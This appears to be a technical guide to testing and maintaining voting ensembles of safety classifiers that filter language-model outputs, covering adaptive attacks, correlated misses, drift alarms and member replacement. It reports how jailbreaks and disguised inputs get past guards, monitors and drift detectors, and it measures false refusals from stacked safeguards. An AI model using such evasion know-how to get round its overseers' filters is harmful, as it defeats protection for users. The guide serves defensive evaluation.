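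For the second test, every safeguard processed the same 800 prompts from the earlier attacks. On Vicuna, two safeguards blocked none of them, two more blocked 7 and 30, and the guard blocked 786. The two that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1 because both had passed on the model's own answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed could see this because they had also run the undefended model on the same prompts. On Llama-2, one activation-based classifier blocked 514 of the 800, but the model would have refused most of those anyway, so the block rate alone would overstate the classifier's protection.

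The third test compared attack success rates against assembled systems with rates predicted from testing each safeguard separately. The prediction counts a request as successful only if it succeeded against every safeguard individually.

| Model and safeguards | Prediction | Assembled system | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
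| Vicuna, the two activation-based classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Results for the full set of seven are too close to zero to compare. In the other rows, the assembled system let through more than predicted. The researchers also assembled three other pairs on Vicuna, and none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

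Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance could explain much of it, because an attack that succeeds on a request in one run may fail on it in the next. Against undefended Vicuna, attacks succeeded about 74% of the time in each run. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula implies that two runs would both succeed on 67% of requests. Treating those two runs as two safeguards would therefore predict seven percentage points of protection where there was none, which is about the gap found for the pairs.

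The evidence that the safeguards interact is much stronger for false refusals, because no attacker's search is involved and the gap between the separate tests and the assembled system was identical in all three runs. The researchers tested the seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna with 100 harmless prompts, and 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On another 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests predicted a refusal rate of 90%, but the assembled system refused 99.5%.

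The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack. In the main test on Vicuna, it cut the attack's success rate from 74% with no safeguards to 3%, far more than any other safeguard did. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of attack with about a thirtieth of the search effort, and the guard cut its success rate only from 22% to 19%.

These numbers do not apply to a voting filter. Any of the seven safeguards could block on its own, so none could be outvoted. The safeguards were not trained on overlapping subsets of one data set, and some involved no training. Both protected models are also small and date from 2023. The method can still be used, and part of it becomes simpler. Members that only read a finished text can't change each other's verdicts, so an operator who has logged their votes on a fixed set of texts can calculate the result of any voting rule exactly. But an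 attacker is not limited to a fixed set of texts, so testing the filter against one requires attacking the assembled filter.

### A test plan for a voting pool

Adaptive testing has repeatedly overturned claims for combined defences, as Li and Li note for image classifiers and Alotaibi and Ahmed for language models. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the design, the training method and the voting rule. They should withhold only a secret that the operator could replace immediately, such as the seed.

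Before anyone attacks the filter, the operator can run the entire pool on the same harmful and harmless texts, log every vote, and have people read the texts that most members miss. They can look for a common cause, such as a dialect that is missing from the training data. The operator can also adapt Alotaibi and Ahmed's control by attacking one member twice and comparing the correlation between those runs with the correlation between attacks on two different members. If the two correlations are about the same, training on different subsets has probably done little to make the members' failures less correlated.

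#### A fair opponent

The baseline for the ensemble should be its best member rather than its average one, because an operator who could run only one member would choose the best. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) set a useful precedent with medical questions by comparing a majority vote with its best member under each condition and reporting how often the models failed together.

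The comparison should also hold computation equal, because the computation for 15 votes could instead run a single larger model trained on all the data. The most informative baselines are therefore the ensemble's best member and the best single classifier that the same amount of computation could run. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the delay and graphics memory that a guardrail adds, alongside attack success and false alarms. The delay and memory figures would show whether the ensemble and the single classifier use equal resources.

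The filters also have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because almost any filter can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. When Cunningham and colleagues compared single classifiers with pairs, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Changing the number of votes needed to block moves a voting filter's false-alarm rate in large jumps, so the operator may have to adjust the members' thresholds to reach the target rate.

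Classifiers with equal false-alarm rates on one collection of texts may have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues' activation-based classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, despite the common setting. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifiers had a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main test. The operator should match the rates on real traffic and check sensitive subjects, such as medicine, separately. Measuring low rates takes a lot of text. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless texts produce only about ten false alarms, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double the measured one. With 100,000 texts, the estimate would usually be within about 20% of the true rate.

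The operator should choose the best member, the thresholds and any voting weights on one set of data and make the final comparison on another. Otherwise the system with the most settings to adjust has an unfair advantage.

#### Attacking the assembled filter

Evaluators should test the voting filter and each system it is compared with against a new attack designed for that system, with the same limit on the number of probes. The guard model's results show why one kind of attack isn't enough, and the worst result deserves more attention than the average. Evaluators should report the attack and the probe limit with every success rate, because the rate means little without them.

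Each attack also needs several independent runs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama-2, the first two control runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run brought the average down to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that.

Counting every vote or attempt as a separate observation can overstate the evidence in a test. Fifteen votes on one text are evidence about only that text. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes as separate observations, 79% of their simulated tests on one group of questions showed a significant difference between two sets of answers, compared with 52% when they counted each question once. Similarly, no attack succeeded in 300 attempts against all seven safeguards around Llama-2, but even if the attempts had been unrelated, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%. The attempts covered only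 100 different requests, so the uncertainty is larger.

Someone also has to decide whether each text that got through was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the grader. Its verdicts on an attack's success differed in 4.7% of repeated pairs of judgments, so they took the majority of five judgments. A human reader who checked 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, counted 494 successes, while the automated graders had counted 402. A test of a voting filter needs a similar human check, preferably by more than one person, because a grader that makes the same mistakes as the members would miss their common failures.

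#### Averaging over random draws

If the voting classifiers are drawn at random, a single verdict on a text depends partly on the draw. The operator should test each text that an attack produces against many draws, or record the votes of the whole pool and calculate the text's chance of passing. The test must also let the attacker repeat probes to average out the randomness.

Two filters with the same average miss rate over draws can still differ in how many harmful texts get through when an attacker resubmits them. One filter might pass each of 100 harmful texts 5% of the time, while another always passes the same five and blocks the other 95, so both miss 5% on average. If an attacker submits every text 100 times, the first filter will pass about 99 of them at least once, and the second will still pass only five. The operator should therefore report the share of harmful texts that get through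 within one, ten and a hundred submissions.

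## Noticing when language has moved on

Even a careful test measures a filter only on the texts its operator had at the time. A year later, the ensemble's classifiers may be unchanged while people write differently, and the filter's own records won't show the extra mistakes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier can fall from 95% to 80% accuracy without producing any error signal. A periodic check against correct labels may find the problem only days or weeks later.

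### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the language that a filter sees, or in what that language means. The shop with the chat assistant might meet any of these:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| New words appear | Customers start writing "doomscrolling" for reading bad news on a phone for hours |
| Old words gain new meanings | "Ice" comes to mean petrol and diesel cars as well as frozen water |
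| The mix of topics shifts | The shop starts selling garden supplies, and questions about slug pellets multiply |
| The policy changes | The shop decides that replies may no longer compare its prices with a rival's |
| Someone disguises wording on purpose | A message spells "discount" with a full stop after every letter, to get past a rule against fake offers |

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives "doomscrolling" and "ice" as examples of language change. A shift in topics can raise the miss rate by making difficult texts more common, even if no member gets worse at any kind of text. A change of policy alters the right answers but not the texts, scores or votes, so an alarm that monitors those can't detect it. But the operator made the change and knows when to relabel. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) notes that a ready-made classifier's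 decisions reflect the policy it learned in training, not the one its new owner wants. The two policies may therefore differ from the classifier's first day in use.

Deliberate disguise differs from other kinds of change because an attacker can watch what the filter does and choose the disguise accordingly. In practice, they occur together. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, lists new slang, evasion tactics and shifting platform norms as reasons why such systems decay.

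### How fast accuracy falls

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest monthly figure for how a detector's performance declines. The team collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month alone. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, or about 0.6 percentage points a month.

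That average is a poor guide to any particular month, because a new technique can raise the miss rate more in a day than nine months of gradual change. About three quarters of the jailbreaks were sampled from just 76 templates according to their popularity on a website, so one popular new template could change the miss rate noticeably. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. When they tried two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the data, even a detector retrained every week caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

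Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on hate speech in Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F-measure on hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603, or about 0.03 a year. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last of the posts, so this doesn't test how a classifier ages.

Much of the fall also seems to come from a change in the mix of posts. One of the other models labelled nearly every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to 29% in 2022. The F-measure falls when harmful texts become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%. An operator who tracks only a combined score can mistake a shift in the mix of posts for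 a change in the filter's performance.

A second experiment tested the effect of new words, using 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word, which was a recent coinage in one and an ordinary synonym in the other. GPT-4o gave the two sentences different verdicts in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%.

Other recent work supports the general pattern but gives no usable rate for harmful text. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies found sharp drops in performance when hate-speech classifiers were tested on data far from their training period. *ParsHate* (2026) found that a Persian model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 also did worse on posts from earlier years. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a vendor's account of a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026, describes six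 threats that the guardrail had missed by the end of June. Three came in an unfamiliar form and three concerned subjects it didn't cover. The company selected these six, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

Classifiers can decay much faster in other settings. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Over 52 weeks without retraining, its ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Because rates of decay differ this much, an operator needs to measure decay on the filter's own traffic.

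### Split votes as an alarm

Disagreement among the members of a voting pool may be a sign that the language has changed, and measuring it takes almost no extra work. Members usually agree on text like their training data. On unfamiliar text they have to extrapolate, and members that learned from different data or features may do so differently.

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this idea on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files. It describes each file by 202 features of its structure and metadata, and runs them through a random forest of 1,000 classification trees. If *v* is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement among them is

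*A* = 2 × |*v* − 0.5|.

Agreement is 100% when all the trees vote the same way and 0% when they split evenly. Smutz and Stavrou called a decision uncertain when agreement fell below 50%, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious".

They applied this rule to 100,000 PDF files from a real network. Antivirus scans made months later flagged 273 of the files as malicious. They used two versions of PDFrate, one trained on 10,000 publicly listed files and the other on more than 100,000 files that their university had collected.

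| Files | Training set | Agreed harmless | Uncertain | Agreed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Public | 98,076 | 1,611 | 40 |
| Harmless | University | 99,217 | 455 | 55 |
| Malicious | Public | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| Malicious | University | 0 | 0 | 273 |

The rule marked 1.6% of all decisions as uncertain with the public training set and 0.46% with the university's. Those decisions included most of the mistakes. With the public set, 203 of the 243 false alarms that a plain majority vote would have raised fell in the uncertain band. With the university's set, 95 of 150 did.

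The evasion test used 900 malicious files, in nine groups of 100, disguised as harmless using methods from two other research teams. For the version with public training data, a plain majority vote would have caught 80 of them. The agreement rule marked 634 as uncertain and 3 as malicious, and passed the other 263 as harmless.

Six of the groups came from a method that imitates harmless files. With this method, 33 of 100 files passed without a warning when the attacker knew PDFrate's features, training data and learning method, but at most 10 did when the attacker lacked the training data or the learning method. In another group, 93 of 100 files passed without a warning because the malicious content sat where none of PDFrate's features could register it, so it could not split the trees' votes.

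The operator can widen or narrow the uncertain band. With the university's training set, narrowing it to between 35% and 65% of the votes cut the share of harmless files marked uncertain from 0.46% to 0.26%. It also raised the share of one attack's files that passed unmarked from 7% to 12%.

In an experiment closer to natural drift, Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest to detect Android malware and left each of 20 malware families out of the training data in turn. On average, the forest marked 75% of the missing family as uncertain and another 8% as malicious. An earlier single classifier had caught 51%. The forest also marked more harmless samples as uncertain than in the previous experiment, about 4.5% of harmless apps.

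The marked files were also useful for retraining. The researchers took the 200 PDFs that the public version had marked as uncertain or malicious in a separate batch of 10,000, and added them to its training data with correct labels. The share of harmless files on which the trees agreed correctly rose from 98.3% to 99.8%, the same as when the researchers added all 10,000. (The paper's conclusion gives the uncertain share as 0.2%, which matches this retrained version.) In both retrained versions, however, slightly less than half of the trees voted to mark 14 of the 273 malicious files as malicious, so a plain majority vote would have missed them.

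Bagging alone may not help an ensemble notice evasion. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 support vector machines and attacked them with files designed to fool a single one. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble marked 99 of 100 files as uncertain or malicious in one attack and 92 of 100 in another. When the members used all the features and differed only in their training examples, as in bagging, it marked none, whatever the sample size. The feature subsets also had to be the right size, because at 12.5% of the features the counts fell to 5 and 1.

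Fine-tuned language models may behave differently from trees or support vector machines. An operator can test this by repeating the Android experiment with them, leaving the latest few months or one whole topic out of training and checking whether the ensemble's members disagree on the omitted data.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, had already used agreement between classifiers to decide when to retrain an ensemble that detected spam blogs. When agreement fell, the system retrained the classifiers, using the ensemble's majority vote as the correct label. It needed significantly fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule and kept its accuracy without new human labels.

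This works as long as the majority is right. Members trained on the same old data may all make the same mistake on a new text, and retraining them on their own verdict would then reinforce it. In the earlier example of shared errors, each of 15 members missed 90% of a difficult tenth of harmful outputs. At least 12 members would agree to pass about 94% of those outputs, putting them outside Smutz and Stavrou's uncertain band, so disagreement would be least likely to flag the texts that cause most of the misses.

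An attacker can aim for this kind of agreement. Sethi and colleagues argue that most drift detectors treat all changes in the data alike, so an attacker can try to evade the detector as well as the classifier. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacks, monitoring the visible members for split votes never raised an alarm.

Rerunning last year's test set doesn't show whether language has changed either, because an unchanged filter gives the same results on the same texts.

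### Four hundred labels a week

To find confident mistakes, people have to label a random sample of the outputs that the filter passed, regardless of how the classifiers voted. Harmful outputs are rare in such a sample, so one week's count is an unreliable sign of change. If 0.5% of passed outputs are harmful, 400 labels a week will turn up two on average, but four or more about one week in seven. If the harmful share doubles, the count will still be two or fewer about one week in four. Eight weeks of labels would show the doubling clearly, with about 32 harmful outputs instead of 16, but by then the problem would have lasted two months.

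Labelling more of the outputs on which the members disagree finds more harmful ones. Suppose the filter passes 100,000 outputs a week, of which 500 are harmful. The members disagree on 2,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. That is one in ten, compared with one in 327 of the rest. The table shows the expected results from 400 labels. The last column is the standard error of the estimated harmful share, whose true value is 0.5%.

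| Labels from split votes | Labels from the rest | Harmful outputs found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (a plain random sample) | 392 | 2 | 0.35 points |
| 40 | 360 | 5 | 0.30 points |
| 200 | 200 | 21 | 0.39 points |
| 400 | 0 | 40 | no estimate possible |

Taking half the labels from outputs on which the members' votes split finds ten times as many harmful outputs, which is useful for retraining and for spotting new tricks. But the overall estimate is slightly worse than with plain random sampling, because most of the uncertainty is in the outputs on which the members agreed. For the estimate alone, taking 40 labels from split votes is about the best choice.

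The operator also has to weight the labels. With 200 labels from each group, each label from the split votes represents 10 outputs and each label from the rest represents 490. An unweighted average of all 400 labels would put the share of harmful outputs at about 5%, ten times the true figure.

The random share matters most when the members are wrong together. If a new slang word lets through 500 more harmful outputs a week, and the members agree on all of them, the harmful share doubles. An operator who labelled only split votes would still find one harmful output in ten. With 360 labels a week from outputs on which the members agree, the operator would expect to find about 12 harmful outputs in four weeks instead of four or five.

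Piet and colleagues retrained a jailbreak detector weekly on its own verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the new data, but only 97.8% when retrained on the half it was least certain about, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught with no retraining. The detector's verdicts are probably least reliable on those uncertain texts, so this result doesn't contradict Smutz and Stavrou's success with 200 correctly labelled files.

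### Scores, appeals and reports

An operator can watch the members' scores without waiting for labels. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from ordinary traffic and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it both detected a change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 messages on average to detect a change.

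Those runs were easy because every message after the change came from the new source, and most were harmful prompts that followed a stream of harmless ones. When only part of the traffic changed, about a fifth of it had to be new for the alarm to detect the change four times in five. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 messages. A rise in harmful outputs from 0.5% to 1% is far below either level.

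Harmless variety in prompts can set off the score alarm too. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator can also run several monitors side by side, as *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes for toxicity moderation.

Appeals come only from people whose text the filter blocked, so a run of complaints about slug pellets can reveal new false alarms, but not misses. User reports can reveal misses, but only when the reader objects to the text. A customer may report an assistant that insults them, but someone who coaxed a dangerous answer out of it won't. The number of appeals and reports also depends on how many people use the service and how easily they can find the form, and an attacker can submit false ones. Published measurements of how quickly either signal reveals drift in a text filter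 are hard to find.

### Natural drift or deliberate evasion

Split votes alone aren't enough to distinguish disguised inputs from new ones. PDFrate's trees split over files that an attacker had disguised, and the Android forest split over malware families that were merely new to it.

Comparing the scores of two classifiers gives a better clue. Leong tested 22 prompts that an automated attack had altered to fool one classifier. That classifier mostly gave them scores typical of harmless text, and an alarm based on its scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary traffic. In a larger test, comparing the two classifiers' scores flagged 37 of 49 inputs that had fooled the first.

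If the voters confidently pass a text but a reserve member flags it, the text may therefore be a targeted evasion. It could also contain new slang, if the reserve member has newer training data. An attacker who knows about the comparison can target both the voters and the reserve member. In Leong's simulation, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

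For jailbreaks, an operator can test whether suspicious wording also works with other harmful requests. Piet and colleagues took prompts that had produced harmful answers, replaced the request in each with ten other harmful requests, and checked how a model responded. Ordinary slang is unlikely to make a model answer several unrelated harmful requests, so wording that does is almost certainly deliberate. The method caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 79% of another, while the trained detector caught 10% and 14%. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. The method works only on reusable jailbreaks and requires ten extra model runs for each suspicious prompt.

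In other cases the best evidence is probably who sends the texts, and in what order. New slang tends to spread over weeks among unrelated accounts and to appear in harmless messages as well. Evasion more often follows a series of blocked near-copies. The pooled monitoring that Brown and colleagues tested can detect such a series. The people who label the weekly sample can also record whether a spelling looks like a disguise. But a disguise that catches on becomes ordinary slang, and an attacker who writes in current slang gives the labellers little evidence of evasion.

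## Replacing members as language changes

When the weekly labels show that the filter is missing more than it used to, the operator of a voting pool can replace a few members at a time. Retraining every member at once would be quicker, but it would lose whatever the old members did well, and one bad batch of labels could spoil the whole filter.

### One round of replacement

People first label recent outputs under the current policy. The sample should include outputs that the filter blocked, or the new members can't learn from its false alarms. Operators can also set traps for attackers. Sethi and colleagues mention earlier work in which automated accounts posed as people on Myspace and Twitter to gather information about spammers.

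The operator then trains candidates on subsets that mix old and new examples, preferably training more candidates than there are places to fill. For example, if the operator has 1,600 newly labelled examples from the past month and 20,000 older ones, each candidate might train on a different selection of 1,000 new examples and 6,000 old ones. New examples would then make up a seventh of each candidate's training data, about twice their share of everything the operator has labelled.

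Next, the candidates run beside the live filter for a week or two, scoring every output without affecting the result. To compare a candidate with the member it would replace, people need to label only outputs on which the two disagree, since on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 1,500 of 100,000 outputs, and the candidate is right on 200 of a random 300 of those, it makes about 500 fewer mistakes per 100,000 outputs. The operator should still count misses and false alarms separately, because the reduction could be entirely in false alarms, with no fewer misses.

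A silent test makes candidates look better than they are, because any recent evasion in the records got past the old members, and nobody has yet tried to evade the candidates. Before admitting them, the operator should have someone attack the pool as it would be after the change.

The operator adds the candidates that pass, retires other members, and resets the threshold. The last step is easy to forget. Without it, if each member's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 7%, a five-vote rule with 15 independent voters would block 0.28% of harmless outputs instead of 0.06%. Storing the retired members lets the operator restore them if the new ones do badly.

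### Choosing what to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI chose examples to label for its moderation filter, a single language model with a separate output for each of eight categories of undesired content. The current model scored a large random sample of real traffic. People then labelled a random selection from that sample, a selection of texts with high scores, and a selection of texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. To keep large sources from crowding out small ones, the team weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size. A source with 10,000 texts would then count ten times as much as one with 100, instead of a hundred times.

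They compared this method with random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 labelled texts in each of three rounds, chosen from 500,000 pieces of traffic. About 40% of the texts that the method chose were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For the rarest category, hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. A random batch of 2,000 would usually contain one such text or none, while one chosen by the method would contain about 13. After three rounds, the model trained on the method's choices was better in every category.

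In a voting pool, the operator can use split votes instead of scores near 0.5, but still needs the random selection to find confident misses.

Markov and colleagues also searched for wrong labels. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. People then checked a sample of the examples where a model disagreed with the label, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, they relabelled everything the models had flagged. This takes less computation with a bagged pool, because for any given example, about 17 of the 45 members will not have trained on it and can vote on its label.

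### Which members should go

Replacing the oldest members is the simplest policy and requires no measurement, but age is an unreliable guide to usefulness. *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with three successive batches of data. The newest batch is too small to train a good classifier by itself. Adding the previous batch makes the classifier worse, because that batch follows a conflicting pattern. The best training set combines the newest batch with the oldest, which resembles it. No age cut-off could include both of these batches and exclude the one between them.

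Another policy is to replace the worst member. *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2003) describes an ensemble that creates and deletes members as their performance changes. On two standard artificial tests, it learned changing patterns almost as well as its underlying methods learned each pattern separately. In a content filter, though, the member with the lowest average accuracy may be the only one that catches a rare kind of harm. A better measure is how many more mistakes the vote would make without that member, which the operator can calculate from logged votes and correct labels.

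Published accounts sometimes disagree about which replacement policy a method uses. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, describe the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm, an early method of this kind, as replacing its oldest member. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes it as removing the least accurate member.

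Elwell and Polikar's own method, Learn++.NSE, trains one new classifier on each batch and reweights all the classifiers by their time-adjusted accuracy on current and past batches. An old classifier can lose most of its influence and regain it if an earlier pattern returns. According to *GOOWE* (2017), the method never discards a classifier. With fine-tuned language models, this would require a lot of computation, because the number to run would grow with every batch. Storing old members takes far fewer resources than running them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, describes systems that store obsolete models and reactivate them when a pattern recurs, including one that removes redundant models from the store. *Concept Drift Adaptation by Exploiting Historical Knowledge* (2017) proposes a method based on diversity for deciding which old models to preserve.

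The right policy also depends on the kind of change. Elwell and Polikar distinguish changes that make old knowledge wrong from changes that only add to it. If the shop bans price comparisons, members trained on the old rule will misclassify those replies, and the operator should retrain or retire them at once, whatever their age. If customers start using a new slang word, the old members still classify everything else correctly, so adding members trained on the word may be enough.

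### Weighting by recent accuracy

An operator can also keep a member but reduce its influence. The accuracy-weighted ensemble, which Wang, Fan and colleagues introduced, does this each time a new batch of labelled data arrives:

1. Train a new member on the batch.
2. Measure every member's error on the batch, using cross-validation for the new one so that it isn't tested on examples it trained on.
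3. Give each member a weight based on that error, and drop members that do no better than chance.
4. Keep the *K* members with the highest weights, and average their scores using those weights.

The error measure is the mean squared error. If a member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its error on that example is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If it gives the correct class only 0.1, its error is 0.81. The comparison is with a classifier that ignores the text and gives each class *c* a probability equal to its share of the batch, *p*(*c*). That classifier's error is

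MSE_r = Σ *p*(*c*) × (1 − *p*(*c*))²,

summed over the classes. The weight of member *i*, whose own error is MSE_i, is

*w*_i = MSE_r − MSE_i.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, MSE_r is 0.25. Suppose four members trained in successive months give these results on the latest batch. "Confidence" is the probability that a member assigns to the class it predicts.

| Member | Share correct | Confidence | Mean squared error | Weight |
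|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| February | 80% | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| January | 70% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| December | 70% | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 (dropped) |

The January and December members are right equally often, but December's is too sure of its mistakes and loses its place.

Now an output arrives that uses a harmful new expression. The March member gives it a score of 0.9, February's 0.1 and January's 0.3. The weighted average is

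(0.16 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.3) / 0.28 = 0.59,

so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. A plain average of the three scores would be 0.43, and the output would get through.

In the same example, March's member holds 57% of the total weight, so if an attacker lowers its score to 0.1, the output passes even when the other two members both give 0.9. Weighting towards the newest members can therefore undo much of the benefit of voting. An operator could avoid this by using the weights only to choose which members to keep, and giving those members equal votes. According to Elwell and Polikar, Gao preferred equal votes because accuracy on the last batch does little to predict accuracy on the next if the data keep changing.

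The algorithm can also drop good members when harm is rare. If only 0.5% of a batch is harmful, MSE_r falls to about 0.005. A member that scores every harmful output at 0.9 and every harmless one at 0.1 separates them perfectly, but its error is 0.01, so the algorithm drops it. The operator can prevent this by testing members on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift from Streaming Imbalanced Data*, Ditzler and Polikar developed two ensemble methods for changing data with rare classes. In related work, they stopped basing the weights on each classifier's plain error. Wang, Fan and colleagues also gave a version for credit card fraud that weights each member by the money it would save.

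"Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams Using Ensemble Classifiers" (Wang et al., 2003) proves that an ensemble whose members are each trained on one batch of data, and weighted in inverse proportion to their errors, does at least as well as a single classifier trained on all those batches together. The proof assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is doubtful for members fine-tuned from the same language model. It also doesn't show that the ensemble does as well as a single classifier trained on fewer, more recent batches.

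*GOOWE* explains that small batches separate old patterns from new ones better but usually produce poorer classifiers, while with large batches the ensemble may react too slowly to sudden change. Wang, Fan and colleagues used batches of 1,000 to 25,000 records, so 1,600 labels a month would be near the bottom of their range.

### How quickly a pool of 45 catches up

Suppose the operator replaces the five oldest of 45 members each month. The whole pool turns over in nine months. Just after each change, it contains five members of every age from zero to eight months, so their average age is four months. The average rises to five months just before the next change.

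| Members replaced each month | Full turnover | Average age just after a change | Today's members still in the pool after three changes | New members to train and check each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 7 months | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 9 months | 4 months | 30 | 60 |
| 9 | 5 months | 2 months | 18 | 108 |
| 15 | 3 months | 1 month | 0 | 180 |

A vote can lag well behind its newest members, even when the average member is only four months old. Suppose a new trick appears that every existing member misses and every member added later catches. The operator replaces five members a month and draws 15 voters at random for each output. The last two columns give the chance that an output using the trick gets through in one attempt.

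| Changes since the trick appeared | Members that catch it | Eight votes needed to block | Five votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 3 | 15 | 95% | 37% |
| 4 | 20 | 70% | 8% |
| 5 | 25 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 30 | 4.8% | 0.01% |

Under majority voting, the filter is almost useless against the trick for three months, even though its newest members recognise it from the first change. A five-vote rule shortens this delay by about two months. For anything urgent, the operator needs a faster remedy than scheduled replacement, such as a hand-written rule that blocks the trick until enough members have learned it. Sethi and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Kantchelian and others to run blacklists and whitelists alongside an ensemble. The operator could also train all 45 existing members on the new examples at once, but they would then all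 learn from the same small batch and might come to share its faults.

The table also shows how long an attacker can keep using a text that gets past the filter. If every replacement catches it, a text that fools all 45 members today will still get through 95% of the time after three changes and 4.8% of the time after six. If the replacements come from the same base model and share its blind spots, they may miss the text too, in which case no amount of turnover will stop it.

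Replacing members faster shortens both periods, but the operator has to pay for more computing time, silent runs and attack tests. The operator also needs to buy more labels to keep the members from becoming more alike, because fifteen candidates trained on the same 1,600 new labels will have more examples in common than five that divide those labels among themselves. Five replacements a month plus an emergency procedure seems a reasonable start for a small operator, who can speed up if the weekly labels show that new tricks keep working for too long.

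### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* connects the decision to retrain with the choice of examples. It updates a single small language model that detects toxic comments, so it is better evidence about choosing examples than about replacing members.

Five monitors track changes in general wording, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. Any one of them can trigger an update. In a test on later posts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the measure of general wording reached 0.08, well below its alarm level of 0.30. But a rise of about three percentage points in the share of comments attacking an identity group triggered an update.

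Each update uses 800 recent examples:

| Share | Examples |
|---|---|
| 35% | Toxic comments to which the model gave low scores |
| 25% | Toxic comments about identity groups that the model was likely to miss |
| 25% | Harmless comments to which the model gave high scores |
| 15% | Comments about which the model was most uncertain |

Sorting comments this way requires knowing which ones are toxic, so the method needs more than 800 labelled comments. In the test on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech gathered to be hard for classifiers, the researchers had 3,000 labelled comments for the update. They set half aside for choosing a new threshold and selected the 800 from the rest.

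The model in that test was trained on an older collection of toxic comments. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, so the last column here gives rates calculated from its other figures.

| Test | Toxic comments caught | Accuracy | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 55.7% | 63% |
| DynaHate, after update | 85.2% | 60.1% | 71% |
| Civil Comments, no update | 84.5% | 81.5% | 22% |
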